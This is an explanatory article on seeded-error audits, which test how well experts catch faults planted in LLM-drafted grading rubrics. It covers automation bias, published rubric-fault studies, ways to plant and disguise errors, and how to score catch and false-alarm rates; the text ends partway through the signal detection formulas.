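# Seeded-error audits of experts who review AI-drafted rubric criteria

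## What is a seeded-error audit of AI-drafted criteria?

A seeded-error audit tests the people who check machine-drafted work. Here, that work is a rubric, a list of criteria that graders use to mark answers to a task. A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, drafts the rubric, and an expert in the subject approves or corrects it. In an audit, the organizer puts known faults, called seeded errors, into some of the drafts before the expert sees them, then counts how many the expert finds. The method is well established in other fields, but apparently nobody has yet published an audit that plants errors in rubric criteria. Most of the evidence on how well it works therefore comes from airport screening, crowd work and expert review of other AI output.

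### From criteria to a score

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on rubrics, defines a rubric as a structured set of explicit criteria for judging a model's output. Each criterion should stand on its own, so that different graders can check it separately and reach the same verdict. In the most fine-grained rubrics, a criterion is a statement that is true or false of the answer.

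Take the question "How much paracetamol can a healthy adult safely take?" A short rubric for it might look like this (the points are illustrative):

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| States that the maximum is 4 g in 24 hours, or eight 500 mg tablets | +10 |
| States that one dose is one or two 500 mg tablets, with at least 4 hours between doses | +5 |
| Warns against also taking other products that contain paracetamol, such as cold and flu remedies | +5 |
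| Tells the reader to seek urgent medical care after a suspected overdose, even without symptoms | +10 |
| Suggests a double dose if the pain is severe | −10 |

The tablet counts and the warning about other products follow *Paracetamol for adults*, an advice page from Britain's National Health Service (NHS), and an NHS patient leaflet gives the daily limit as 4 g. The overdose criterion is less obvious. *Paracetamol*, a page from the Irish health service (HSE), advises people who have taken too much to get medical advice even if they feel well, because serious liver damage may come later. Someone who thinks of the drug as a headache pill could read a rubric without that criterion and not notice anything missing.

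A grader, these days often another LLM, marks each criterion as met (x = 1) or not met (x = 0). If criterion *i* carries *wᵢ* points, the score is

S = Σ *wᵢxᵢ* ÷ (sum of the positive *wᵢ*)

An answer that gives the limit, the single dose and the warning about cold remedies, but leaves out overdose, earns 20 of 30 points, or 0.67. If it also suggests doubling the dose for bad pain, it drops to 10 of 30. If the overdose criterion is deleted from the rubric, the maximum falls to 20 points. The first answer then scores 20 of 20, and nothing in that score would make a reader suspect a missing criterion.

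This style of scoring, with points from −10 to +10, comes from HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations that OpenAI released in 2025. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) sets out the rule in full. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which a clinician asks about a hemophilia patient whose bleeding will not stop and whose blood pressure is falling. The rubric gives 10 points for an instruction to call for help in the first sentence or two, 7 for mentioning intravenous fluids and 8 for a specific dose of clotting factor, and it deducts 10 for failing to direct the user to emergency help. The AI assistant's answer covered only the fluids, so it scored −3 out of a possible 25. Because two of the criteria concern the same omission, an early instruction to call for help would have both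 earned 10 points and avoided the deduction, raising the score to 17.

Developers use such scores to compare models and to train them. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a model write 16 answers to each prompt and a second LLM grade them against a rubric. They used the grades as the reward, the number that training pushes a model to increase. A false criterion makes a benchmark score less accurate, but it does more harm in training, because the model learns to satisfy it.

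Gunjal and colleagues used LLM-written rubrics directly as rewards, and their results help explain why people let models draft criteria. In one comparison on HealthBench questions, a model trained with LLM-written rubrics scored 35.9%, against 34.8% for one trained with human-written rubrics. The drafting LLM had reference answers in that run; when it drafted without them, the trained model's score fell to 32.0%. These scores are averages over 1,000 test prompts, so they could be respectable even if many individual criteria were wrong.

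### Draft, revise, review

According to Chen and colleagues, 262 physicians wrote HealthBench's 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, nearly ten per conversation. The physicians did not rely on AI drafts. The survey describes cost as the basic limit of this approach.

ByteDance Seed's *XpertBench* (2026), from a research group at the Chinese company ByteDance, describes a cheaper route. The benchmark has 1,346 professional tasks in fields such as law, finance, education and medicine, and most of its rubrics have 15 to 40 criteria. The process runs as follows:

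1. An expert submits a task from his or her own working life, together with a reference answer. An LLM (Claude Opus 4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro) drafts a rubric from the two.
2. The same expert, or another annotator, revises the draft. Each criterion must state one requirement that a grader can mark true or false. The expert also gives each a weight from 1 to 10.
3. At least one further expert in the same field reviews every criterion for factual validity, clarity and weight, and sends faulty lines back. The loop continues until no issues remain.
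4. Senior experts spot-check about 30% of the tasks. The team heavily revises or discards any task with faults beyond repair.

In other benchmarks, experts contribute before the AI does, but the projects still rely on experts to approve what the AI writes. For *ICBCBench* (2026), which tests financial research, experts write the first rubric, GPT-5.4 refines it, and at least three more experts review the result. For *PhysicianBench* (2026), physicians comment on the materials of a medical task, an AI agent revises them, and physicians then review and approve the task.

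### What an approval leaves open

Suppose a draft has 20 criteria, all sound. A careful expert who checks each one against the literature and a hurried expert who skims the page both approve all 20, so their records are identical. If one criterion is false, the careful expert may correct it and approve the other 19, but nobody downstream knows that the draft contained an error, so they have no reason to question the hurried expert's 20 approvals. The better the drafting model, the more often the two experts' records match.

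Counting edits does not help much, because an expert can polish the wording of six criteria and leave a wrong dose in the seventh. An untouched line is just as ambiguous. It may be correct, or the expert may have noticed a fault and not acted on it. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI judge of teaching videos, experts often recognized faulty AI output without changing their own ratings. A second reviewer and a senior spot-check add chances to find a fault, but their approvals raise the same doubt as the first expert's.

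XpertBench's appendix prints one task with a rubric that belongs to another. The task, listed under "Education", asks for a dialogue between Confucius and Socrates on life and death, but the rubric is for a school lesson on reading digital clocks. The dialogue task appears again under "Humanities", so this is probably a layout mistake in the appendix, and the benchmark itself may be fine. Still, most of the clock criteria are specific enough to seem reasonable when read one at a time, so a reviewer who checked only their form could pass most of them without noticing the mismatch.

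Descriptions of a benchmark can even omit the LLM's role in drafting its rubrics. Chen and colleagues list XpertBench and HealthBench among rubrics built by human experts, although XpertBench's rubrics began as LLM drafts.

### Automation bias and vigilance

Research on automation gives good reason to think that experts don't reliably exercise as much independent judgment when reviewing a machine's draft as when writing from scratch, so hurried approval is a reasonable concern.

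Automation bias is undue reliance on a machine's suggestion. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, repeats a definition by Mosier and colleagues, which describes people using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The definition covers both following wrong advice and overlooking a problem because the machine did not raise it. A rubric reviewer can make either mistake, by accepting a false criterion or by failing to notice that a necessary one is missing.

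*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, takes its clearest estimate of the effect of incorrect AI suggestions from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced readers the drop was smaller, from 82.3% to 45.5%.

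The percentages do not transfer to rubrics, because rating a mammogram is a single judgment about an image, whereas a rubric reviewer reads a list of plain statements and can look most of them up. The effect is probably in the same direction for rubric reviewers, though. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomized trial in which physicians who used an LLM for diagnosis also showed automation bias, and their task was closer to reading a draft.

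Vigilance is sustained attention to rare faults or signals, and it tends to fade. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, trace the study of this decline to Mackworth's experiments of 1948, in which people watched or listened for occasional brief targets. They detected fewer as the session went on, and the drop was robust after the first half hour. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the drop. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, which suggests that sterner instructions may not fix rubric review.

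The half-hour figure from Mackworth's task does not apply directly to rubric review, because reviewers set their own pace and each criterion stays on the screen until they move on. The closer parallel is that faults are rare in both tasks. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, a 2019 article on medical decision software, describes automation complacency, in which people are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has generally been reliable, when they have several tasks at once and when they are at the end of a shift. If the same holds for rubrics, better drafting models will leave fewer faults in the drafts but also make reviewers worse at finding those that remain. Feedback might counter this, but ordinary review offers little of it, because nobody has a list of the criteria that were wrong.

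### The four steps of an audit

A seeded-error audit creates such a list. It has two precursors. Airport security uses threat image projection (TIP), software that tests screeners by inserting images of fictional weapons or bombs into X-ray pictures of real baggage. Crowdsourcing uses gold questions, tasks with known answers that an organizer mixes into the work to check the worker.

The organizer first plants errors in some of the drafts, either by making a sound criterion wrong or by deleting a necessary one, and keeps a private record of every change. In the paracetamol rubric, the organizer might raise the daily maximum or remove the line on overdose. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) reports a similar exercise on ten published psychology papers, with ten errors in each, some made by altering clauses and some by deleting them. That exercise tested AI reviewers, so it is a model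 for planting errors but provides no evidence of how well experts would find them.

Next, the expert reviews the altered drafts along with ordinary ones. The instructions, deadline and tools should be the same as usual, and nothing should mark which drafts the organizer altered. If an expert normally has ten minutes per rubric but gets an hour in the audit, the result will measure how well they review when given an hour.

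The organizer then scores the review against the private record. The main result is the catch rate, the share of seeded errors that the expert detected. This rate means little unless the organizer has defined "detected". For example, if an expert changes a false limit of 6 g to an equally false 5 g, whether that counts as a catch depends on whether the rule requires a flag, a rejection or an accurate correction. The organizer also needs the false-alarm rate, the share of sound criteria that the expert wrongly rejected or changed, because an expert who objects to every criterion will flag all the wrong ones without distinguishing them from the sound ones.

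Last, the organizer removes or repairs every seeded error that the expert left in place, before anyone uses the rubric to grade or train a model. Reversing the recorded changes is not enough, because an expert who believed a false daily limit may have adjusted the criterion on single doses to agree with it. The organizer therefore also has to reread the lines around each seeded error. Airport screening doesn't need this step, because a fictional bomb that a screener misses was never in the bag. But a false dose limit left in a rubric will make correct answers lose points, regardless of who put it there.

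## Which errors should be planted, and how?

An expert's catch rate shows how well they review ordinary drafts only if the seeded errors resemble the ones models make. Suppose a drafting model rarely gets a number wrong but often leaves out a necessary criterion. An audit full of false numbers would then test a skill the expert seldom needs, and might not test whether the expert notices missing criteria. The organizer therefore has to start with errors that models have made.

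### The faults that rubrics have

In *RIFT*, Qi, Dickens and colleagues (2026) present what they believe is the first taxonomy of rubric faults. Three experts criticized 85 rubrics, some written by people and some by LLMs, and sorted their criticisms into categories. GPT-5.2 proposed the first set of categories, and the experts revised it. They stopped after four rounds, when further rubrics revealed no new kinds of fault.

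The eight failure modes fall under three headings. Reliability failures make graders disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion. Content validity failures make a rubric measure the wrong thing or omit part of what it should measure. Consequential validity failures distort the final score, for example by letting padded answers do well. The table shows the percentage of human-written and synthetic (machine-written) rubrics in which the annotators found each failure.

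| Heading | Failure mode | Fault | Human-written | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Subjective | Relies on words such as "clear" or "appropriate" without defining them | 52.6% | 86.7% |
| Reliability | Non-atomic | Packs several requirements into one criterion | 26.3% | 60.0% |
| Reliability | Ungrounded | Asks the grader to check a fact but gives nothing to check it against | 42.1% | 46.7% |
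| Content validity | Misaligned or rigid | Grades the wrong thing, assumes something false or demands more than the task does | 63.2% | 20.0% |
| Content validity | Missing criteria | Leaves a requirement of the task untested | 47.4% | 36.7% |
| Consequential validity | Hackable | Lets an answer earn a top score through padding | 0.0% | 13.3% |
| Consequential validity | Low signal | Gives similar scores to good and bad answers | 21.1% | 40.0% |
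| Consequential validity | Redundant | Scores the same thing more than once | 26.3% | 23.3% |

Vague and bundled criteria were clearly more common in the synthetic rubrics. The gap for missing criteria is too small to mean much, because the percentages appear to come from only 19 human-written and 30 synthetic rubrics. The high figure for misaligned or rigid human-written rubrics may partly reflect their length. The annotators labeled whole rubrics, and one of the two human-written sources averages more than 1,000 words per rubric, so its rubrics had many more lines that could be too strict.

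A later version of the paper has nine modes under two headings. It separates "misaligned" from "rigid", drops "low signal" and adds "miscalibrated weighting", where an answer can fail the main task and still score well on secondary points.

Neither version of RIFT has a mode for criteria that are factually false. A criterion that wrongly puts the daily maximum of paracetamol at 6 g is objective, covers one requirement and gives the grader a figure to check. It would presumably count as misaligned, since that mode includes incorrect assumptions, but the taxonomy mostly covers whether a rubric works as a measuring instrument. An organizer who hires a pharmacist wants to know whether the pharmacist notices the 6 g, so the seeded errors have to include factual errors as well as those on RIFT's list.

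### What drafting models get wrong

In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how much worse a model's own rubric is than a human one. Their benchmark has 1,147 comparison pairs, each with an instruction and two answers, one of which people preferred. They selected hard cases, including pairs in which the worse answer is longer or better formatted. Two annotators independently wrote rubrics from the instruction alone, and a senior reviewer merged them. An LLM judge then decided which answer was better with no rubric, with a rubric it had written, or with the human one.

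Gemini 3 Pro chose correctly in 57.3% of pairs without a rubric, 60.4% with a rubric it wrote itself and 82.5% with a human-written one. The other six models scored 25 to 28 percentage points higher with the human rubric than with their own. Sampling more rubrics from a model, or having it refine its draft, did not close the gap. Part of the gap could exist because the people who wrote the rubrics and the people who judged the answers share tastes, and newer models may draft better rubrics. Even so, the gap is large enough that reviewers have plenty to fix in AI-drafted rubrics.

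Much of it seems to come from omissions. Zhang and colleagues compared criteria from five rubric-writing methods with human ones, and the methods recovered only 26.3% to 53.8% of the human criteria. Of the generated criteria, 54.1% to 76.2% matched nothing in the human rubric. The paper calls this the hallucination rate, which is misleading because an unmatched criterion can be true and even useful. Most human rubrics in the benchmark have four to six criteria, while three of the five methods averaged more than 13. If a draft of 15 criteria covered all five human ones exactly once, the other ten would still count as hallucinations.

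RubricBench provides better evidence of unnecessary criteria. It rated 574 human-written and 732 LLM-written criteria for strictness and necessity. Of the LLM-written criteria, 17.9% got the lowest necessity rating, compared with 10.1% of the human-written ones, and 12.8% got the highest strictness rating, compared with 7.7%. The strictness result differs from RIFT's finding that human rubrics are more often rigid. Both results can be right, because the studies used different tasks and RIFT counted rubrics with at least one such fault, while RubricBench rated individual criteria. The count per criterion is more useful for an audit because the reviewer approves a rubric line by line.

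*RubricRAG* (Dhole, 2026) found similar omissions in medicine by comparing criteria drafted by a fairly small model, Qwen3-14B, with the physician-written rubrics in HealthBench. When the model drafted without examples, it missed 56.4% of the physicians' criteria, and 55.7% of its criteria matched none of theirs. When it first saw rubrics for similar questions, both figures fell to about 41%, but its criteria overlapped more with one another. These percentages depend heavily on how alike two criteria must be to count as a match. With a looser threshold, only 8.7% of the criteria drafted without examples went unmatched.

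One of the drafts that Dhole prints has a different kind of fault. It gives negative points to criteria that describe good behavior. The user is in labor at a small rural health post with no surgery unit and asks what to do if there are complications. Five of the draft's ten criteria have positive points totaling 17. The other five, such as not downplaying the urgency of complications, have negative points that also total 17. Under HealthBench's scoring rule, an answer that does everything right scores 17 − 17 = 0. An answer that differs only in downplaying the urgency avoids a 4-point deduction and scores higher.

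When the model had similar rubrics to imitate, it made this mistake in only one of 12 criteria. But other rubrics drafted without examples may also contain it. On 300 test questions, human-written answers averaged −0.035 under the rubrics drafted without examples and 0.366 under the physicians' rubrics. Reversed signs would help explain the negative average.

In most of these experiments the model saw only the question. XpertBench's drafting models also had an expert's reference answer, which probably reduces omissions. An organizer should therefore treat the published rates as a rough guide and adjust them using the errors found in the project's own drafts.

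### Six kinds of seeded error

The table applies the main faults to the paracetamol rubric. Each example is a single change to an otherwise sound draft.

| Seeded error | Example | Nearest RIFT mode | What the reviewer should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| False fact | "States that a person who feels well after an overdose needs no medical care" (+10) | Misaligned | Correct the claim |
| Wrong threshold | "…with at least 2 hours between doses" (+5) | Misaligned | Restore the 4 hours |
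| Reversed sign or wrong weight | "Suggests a double dose if the pain is severe" (+10) | None for the sign; miscalibrated weighting for the weight | Make the points negative |
| Vague wording | "Gives appropriate advice on dosing" (+10) | Subjective | Name the dose |
| Irrelevant requirement | "Names the year in which paracetamol first went on sale" (+5) | Misaligned or rigid | Delete the line |
| Deleted necessary criterion | The line on overdose is gone | Missing criteria | Write a criterion that covers it |

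The evidence from model-written rubrics favors planting many deletions, plus vague and irrelevant criteria. It doesn't show how often models write false facts or wrong thresholds, because comparing their criteria with a human rubric doesn't distinguish a false criterion from a true but extra one. Those errors belong in the audit even if they are rare. A wrong dose can do more harm than a vague adjective, and catching it takes the subject knowledge that the organizer is paying for. An editor with no medical training could use a reference page to fix "appropriate advice on dosing" but might never question a wrong dosing interval that looks precise.

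### Two errors in the paracetamol rubric

Here is the rubric with one wrong and one missing criterion, as the reviewer would see it:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| States that the maximum is 4 g in 24 hours, or eight 500 mg tablets | +10 |
| States that one dose is one or two 500 mg tablets, with at least 2 hours between doses | +5 |
| Warns against also taking other products that contain paracetamol, such as cold and flu remedies | +5 |
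| Suggests a double dose if the pain is severe | −10 |

The organizer has shortened the interval between doses from 4 hours to 2 and deleted the criterion on overdose.

An answer that gives the right limit, dose and interval, warns about other products and tells the reader to seek urgent care after an overdose earns 30 of 30 points under the original rubric. Under the altered one, it loses the 5 points for the interval, gets nothing for its advice on overdose and scores 15 of 20, or 0.75. A worse answer, which gives the interval as 2 hours and never mentions overdose but gets the rest right, scores 15 of 30 under the original rubric and 20 of 20 under the altered one, so the two changes together put it ahead of the better answer.

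A competent reviewer looks up the interval, changes the 2 back to a 4 and leaves the rest of the line alone. Deleting the line would remove the false number, but also the rubric's only check on single doses.

Because the missing criterion leaves no line to check, the reviewer has to work out what a safe answer contains, ideally before reading the draft, and then notice that no criterion covers overdose. The repair is a new criterion with substantial weight. It need not match the wording of the deleted line. For example, "Advises getting medical help at once after taking too much, even when feeling well" would do. Adding overdose to the line about cold remedies would be a worse repair, because that criterion would then test two things and the grader could not give credit for only one.

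The interval is a better place to plant an error than the daily maximum. The first line gives the maximum in both grams and tablets, so an organizer who raised it to 6 g would also have to change eight tablets to twelve. Otherwise a reviewer could catch the error by arithmetic, without knowing anything about paracetamol.

### How to build the set

The most realistic source of errors to plant is a project's earlier corrections. If the project saves the criteria its reviewers sent back, along with the corrections, it has natural errors paired with the right versions. The organizer can put a faulty criterion back into its draft and give the draft to an expert who has never seen it. But these records include only errors that somebody caught, so they are likely to lack the hardest ones to catch.

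A model can produce further errors by altering sound criteria, and the later version of RIFT describes how. Qi and colleagues give an LLM the task, the whole rubric and the numbers of the criteria to change, and tell it not to change any other line or mention the alteration. To make a criterion misaligned, the model rewrites it to grade something the task did not ask for or to include a false assumption, while keeping it on topic and professional in tone. To make a criterion too rigid, the model rewrites it to require one exact phrasing, format or method where the task allows several. Deleting a criterion does not require a model. The procedure checks that the model has returned exactly one replacement per target and requests a repair if it has not.

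Qi and colleagues used the altered rubrics to test automated quality signals, so their results do not show what human reviewers would catch. In the experiment with the most detailed results, they altered half the criteria in each rubric. An audit should usually alter only one or two, because a draft with 10 bad criteria out of 20 would make any reviewer suspicious. The experiment does suggest that some types of error can be much harder to detect than others. When the model made criteria hackable, an LLM-scored measure of how essential the criteria were fell by 2.83 standard deviations. When it removed the references that graders need to check a fact, no signal moved by more than 0.32.

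Once the organizer has altered the criteria, independent experts must confirm that each change introduces an error. Two or three specialists who had no part in making the change can compare the original and altered lines, unlabeled and in random order, then decide which is right and cite a source. If they disagree, the organizer should drop the item, because a reviewer who leaves it unchanged may agree with one of the specialists.

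People are likely to disagree about some types of error. In RIFT's validation round, two annotators judging whether a rubric was misaligned or rigid agreed 80% of the time, the lowest rate among the eight error types. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.57, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

LLMs are a poor substitute for the specialists because they do not agree on what is wrong with a rubric. Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, had five LLM judges look for RIFT's failure modes in the 1,135 physician-written criteria of HealthBench Professional, a benchmark of clinicians' conversations with AI. One judge called 11.4% of the criteria non-atomic and another 29.6%. Average kappa between judges ranged from only 0.08 to 0.30 across failure modes. The same models agreed well, at 0.74 to 0.88, on whether an answer met a given criterion.

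#### Severity and difficulty

The organizer should then grade each error for severity, meaning the harm it would do if it stayed in the rubric, and for difficulty, meaning how hard it is to notice. The two grades can differ. For example, a reversed sign on a 10-point criterion does a lot of damage but is easy to spot for anyone who checks the points column.

An organizer can measure the severity of a planted error by grading a batch of existing answers with both the original and the altered rubric and comparing the scores. Dixit and Hosseini made the same kind of comparison in their main experiment. They took criteria of the form "at least one of the following", split each into separate lines with an equal share of the points, and had the same LLM grade the same answers again. Only the rubric had changed, so any shift in the scores came from it. On conversations with such criteria, scores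 fell by as much as 15.9 percentage points, although in a comparison of six models the ranking stayed the same. The specialists should also rate the potential harm of each error, because a dangerous criterion may not affect the scores if no answer in the batch involves what it covers.

Counting faults would be a weak substitute for this. Qi and colleagues found that rubrics averaged 3.66 fault labels when an LLM judge using them disagreed with human preferences and 3.15 when it agreed. The correlation between fault count and disagreement was only 0.16.

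To estimate how hard the planted errors are to catch, a few experts who will not take part in the audit can review the altered drafts without being told what to look for. It also helps to record what a reviewer needs to catch each error. Some errors are visible in the criterion itself, some require a quick look at a reference, and others require knowledge that a specialist has but might not think to apply.

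#### Disguise

The altered lines should match their neighbors in length, units, vocabulary and range of points, and they should appear at the start, middle and end of drafts. If only the altered lines have passed through a second model, their style may let the reviewer pick them out without checking the content. As a simple precaution, the same model can paraphrase some sound criteria in the same drafts. The specialists should then check that the paraphrases haven't changed the meaning.

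Deletions leave traces too, such as a gap in the numbering or a total of 90 points in a project whose rubrics always add up to 100. Qi and colleagues rescale the remaining weights to keep the total constant. This hides the missing points but changes the weight of every surviving criterion, so the organizer has to be able to undo the rescaling as well as the deletion.

#### Untouched drafts and records

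Some drafts should go to the reviewer without planted errors. If every draft had one, experts would soon learn to expect it. The sound criteria in these drafts also help the organizer measure the false-alarm rate.

Untouched drafts can still contain errors. By majority vote, Dixit and Hosseini's five LLM judges found a missing criterion in 89.1% of HealthBench Professional's conversations. The judges disagree so much that the figure may be far too high, but physician-written rubrics do contain faults. In the rubric for the woman at the rural health post, one criterion awards 7 points for saying that light pressure may help in prolonged labor, while another deducts 10 points for advising light abdominal pressure to stimulate contractions. An objection to either criterion would be reasonable and should not count as a false alarm. The specialists should therefore check the untouched drafts too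 and list the natural errors they find.

For every altered rubric, Qi and colleagues store which criteria they targeted, the text before and after, and the number of criteria in both versions. An audit needs a few more entries:

- the original position and points of each changed or deleted criterion, and any rescaling of the others;
- the source that shows the change to be an error, and who confirmed it;
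- the ratings for severity and difficulty;
- which expert received which version.

With this record the organizer can restore the rubric after the review.

### Inserted errors are too isolated

Inserted errors are convenient because the organizer knows where they are and what the correct text was. But they are usually isolated faults in sound drafts, whereas a natural error can recur throughout a rubric. For example, the draft for the rural health post repeats one misunderstanding about negative points in five separate lines.

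Zhang and colleagues describe a subtler case. A user asks what the savings will be on 120,000 over 30 years but gives no interest rate. The human rubric rewards asking for the rate. The model's rubric rewards correct arithmetic on an assumed rate, so an answer that makes up 3% and calculates scores higher. A reviewer could check that arithmetic, find nothing wrong and approve the rubric, because the mistake is assuming that the question has a numerical answer. In another of their cases, a user wants Java code that converts database queries from one system to another in "all the cases", which is impossible. The human rubric requires the answer to say so, while the model's rubric requires particular programming libraries.

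Changing a 4 to a 2 does not imitate errors like these. An organizer can get closer by altering several lines to fit one false premise, for instance by rewriting the paracetamol rubric as though the question were about a child. This makes the specialists' work harder because they must confirm that the premise is wrong and check every line that depends on it. Recycled natural errors keep such patterns if the organizer restores the whole faulty draft instead of a single line. If a project has a good log of corrections, recycled errors should probably make up most of the set, with model-made alterations for types missing from the log.

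### Why missing criteria are harder to plant

One good reference is enough to prove that a dosing interval is wrong. If the planted error is a deleted criterion, the organizer has to show that a good answer needs that criterion and that no other criterion covers it.

Whether a criterion is necessary is often a matter of judgment. The question about paracetamol asks how much a healthy adult can safely take and does not mention overdose. One pharmacist may consider overdose advice essential, while another may see it as a useful extra. If the organizer deletes the overdose criterion and the second pharmacist approves the draft, the organizer can't tell whether that pharmacist overlooked the omission or thought the criterion unnecessary.

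*RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses weights to separate mandatory criteria from optional ones. Its 2,593 criteria, written for 101 research tasks, have weights from −5 to 5. A criterion weighted 4 or 5, positive or negative, is mandatory for an adequate answer, and the rest are optional. An organizer with such a rubric can choose which mandatory criteria to delete. Specialists still need to confirm the labels, because the benchmark's experts had strong backgrounds in science or technology and worked on familiar topics, but were not necessarily specialists in them.

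Sharma and colleagues had people write every criterion from scratch because they worried that experts who only verify an LLM's draft would stay too close to it. The specialists who confirm a deletion may do the same if they see the draft first, and accept its criteria as complete. It is better to give them only the question, have each list what a good answer needs, and delete only criteria that appear on every list.

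The organizer also has to check whether other criteria overlap with the one to be deleted. In the physicians' rubric for the rural health post, one criterion gives 10 points for advising the user to arrange immediate transport with the staff. Deleting it would not create a real gap, because other criteria reward an urgent transfer and one deducts 10 points for failing to advise preparing for it. The criterion on cord prolapse, where the umbilical cord slips out ahead of the baby, is a better one to delete. It gives 7 points for telling the user to raise the hips and not push the cord back in. Another criterion mentions cord prolapse, but only in a list of complications that the answer should name.

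An auditor can test whether deleting a criterion leaves a gap by writing two answers that differ only on that point and grading both with the shortened rubric. With only the overdose line deleted from the paracetamol rubric, an answer with overdose advice and one without it can both score 20 of 20, so no other criterion covers the point. If the scores differ, another criterion already tests it. Qi and colleagues select criteria to delete without this check, which is reasonable for comparing automated signals across many rubrics. In an audit, skipping the check would produce some "missing" criteria that nobody needs to replace.

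Their results also show that a deletion leaves a reviewer little to notice. After they removed half the criteria, an average of 7.3 per rubric, the remaining ones looked as sound as before when scored individually. The clearest sign was the rubric's shorter length, but a reviewer who sees only the altered draft cannot tell how long the original was.

When AI drafts omit criteria, the missing ones are often about what an answer should refuse or admit, so planted errors should include omissions of this kind. On RubricBench's safety questions, Gemini 3 Flash chose the better answer in 25.3% of pairs when it wrote its own rubric using one method, and in 91.3% when it used the human criteria. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to missing criteria on when to refuse. An audit that deleted only routine content, such as a standard dose, would not test whether experts notice these omissions.

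Finally, the model may have omitted other necessary criteria from the same draft. A reviewer may miss the planted omission but add one of these. That is good reviewing, but it doesn't count as catching the seeded error. Once specialists have confirmed the new criterion, the organizer can add its omission to the next set.

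## What does a catch rate measure, and how many planted errors does it take?

The organizer needs a rule for what counts as catching a planted error. In the paracetamol line, for example, the organizer shortened the interval between doses from 4 hours to 2. One expert might write "please check this" beside the line, another might delete it because it seems fussy, a third might change the 2 to a 3, and a fourth might change it to a 4 and cite a reference. All four reacted to the faulty line, but only the fourth corrected it, and the expert who deleted it may never have noticed the wrong number.

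For each seeded error, the organizer can record whether the expert flagged or changed the line, whether the expert's reason concerned the planted fault, and whether the final line is correct. Suppose an expert flags or changes 30 of 40 altered lines, names the planted fault in 26 and repairs 22. The catch rate is 75%, 65% or 55%, depending on which of these counts as a catch. Counting only named faults is the best test of noticing, because it excludes lines the expert deleted for another reason. Counting only correct repairs is better if nobody will look at the line again. In a process like XpertBench's, where reviewers send faulty lines back for revision, naming the fault may be enough.

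Asking experts to justify every edit can change the audit's result, because they may read more carefully. A project that wants reasons in the audit should therefore ask for them in ordinary reviews too.

*EduPanel* counted catches from experts' ratings and measured revisions separately. Its experts rated their agreement with each AI-generated score from 1 to 5, and a rating of 1 or 2 on a planted error counted as a catch. By that rule, they caught 44% of the planted errors, with a false-alarm rate of 10% on correct scores. A rating of 3 on a planted error counted as a miss, though the expert may have had doubts. Catch rates from different studies are hard to compare unless the studies used similar rules.

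### Matching an added criterion to a deleted one

When the seeded error is a deletion, the expert usually responds by adding a criterion, and someone has to decide whether it replaces the deleted one. Similar wording is a poor test because a good replacement can use different words. "Mentions the risk of overdose" also shares a key word with the deleted criterion, but an answer could meet it without ever telling the reader to seek care.

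A better rule is to count the addition as a match if a grader using it would separate the same answers as the deleted criterion did. The organizer can test this with the two answers used to confirm that the deletion left a gap, one with the overdose advice and one without. If only the answer with the advice meets the new criterion, the expert has repaired the rubric on that point. A marginal note such as "nothing here about overdose" counts as noticing the gap but not repairing it, as does adding the advice to the line about cold remedies.

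People who judge these matches should not know which expert wrote the addition or which criterion the organizer deleted from that draft. They can compare each addition with several candidate criteria, including some deleted from other drafts on related questions, and choose one or none. Otherwise they may look for a match because they expect one. Two judges can work independently, with a third to settle disagreements.

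Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) automated this step in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*. They planted 357 errors in 30 scientific papers and had AI systems review them. Three LLMs from different companies then decided by majority vote whether each review had found each error. All three agreed in 93.5% of 4,084 decisions. One of the LLMs rechecked the uncertain cases with the full paper, which changed only 2.7% of all decisions. These figures show consistency, but three models can share a mistake, and the check against a human annotator covered only one paper. The LLMs also saw the list of planted errors next to the review, which could have made them more likely to count an error as found.

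If an LLM does the matching, the organizer should measure its errors and correct for them. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge similarity and tested it on 164 pairs. The model recognized 87.1% of true matches and 96.8% of non-matches. The usual correction for a judge like this is

true share = (observed share + *s* − 1) ÷ (*r* + *s* − 1)

where *r* is the share of true matches that the judge recognizes and *s* the share of non-matches. If this judge found a match for 50% of the deletions, the corrected share would be (0.50 + 0.968 − 1) ÷ (0.871 + 0.968 − 1), or about 56%. The correction assumes that the judge does as well on rubric criteria as on the test pairs, so an audit would need test pairs of its own.

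### Why a catch rate needs a false-alarm rate

An expert can raise their catch rate by objecting to more lines. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, GPT-5.5 without extended reasoning made 704 comments on ten papers and caught 66 of the 100 planted errors. Claude Opus 4.8 made 227 comments and caught 52. These results don't show whether GPT-5.5 is the better reviewer or just comments more, because nobody checked whether the other comments were correct.

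People can differ in the same way. *Don't overthink it*, a study of how people find errors in business process diagrams, reports that high-performing experts found errors no more often than weaker ones. But they were more often right about diagrams that had no errors, which a catch rate doesn't measure.

Signal detection theory separates skill from readiness to object. It assumes that each criterion gives the expert some degree of suspicion, and that the expert objects when the suspicion passes a personal threshold. Wrong criteria arouse more suspicion on average than sound ones, but the two groups overlap. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give these formulas:

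d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) ÷ 2

- H is the hit rate, here the catch rate, written as a proportion.
- F is the false-alarm rate, also as a proportion.
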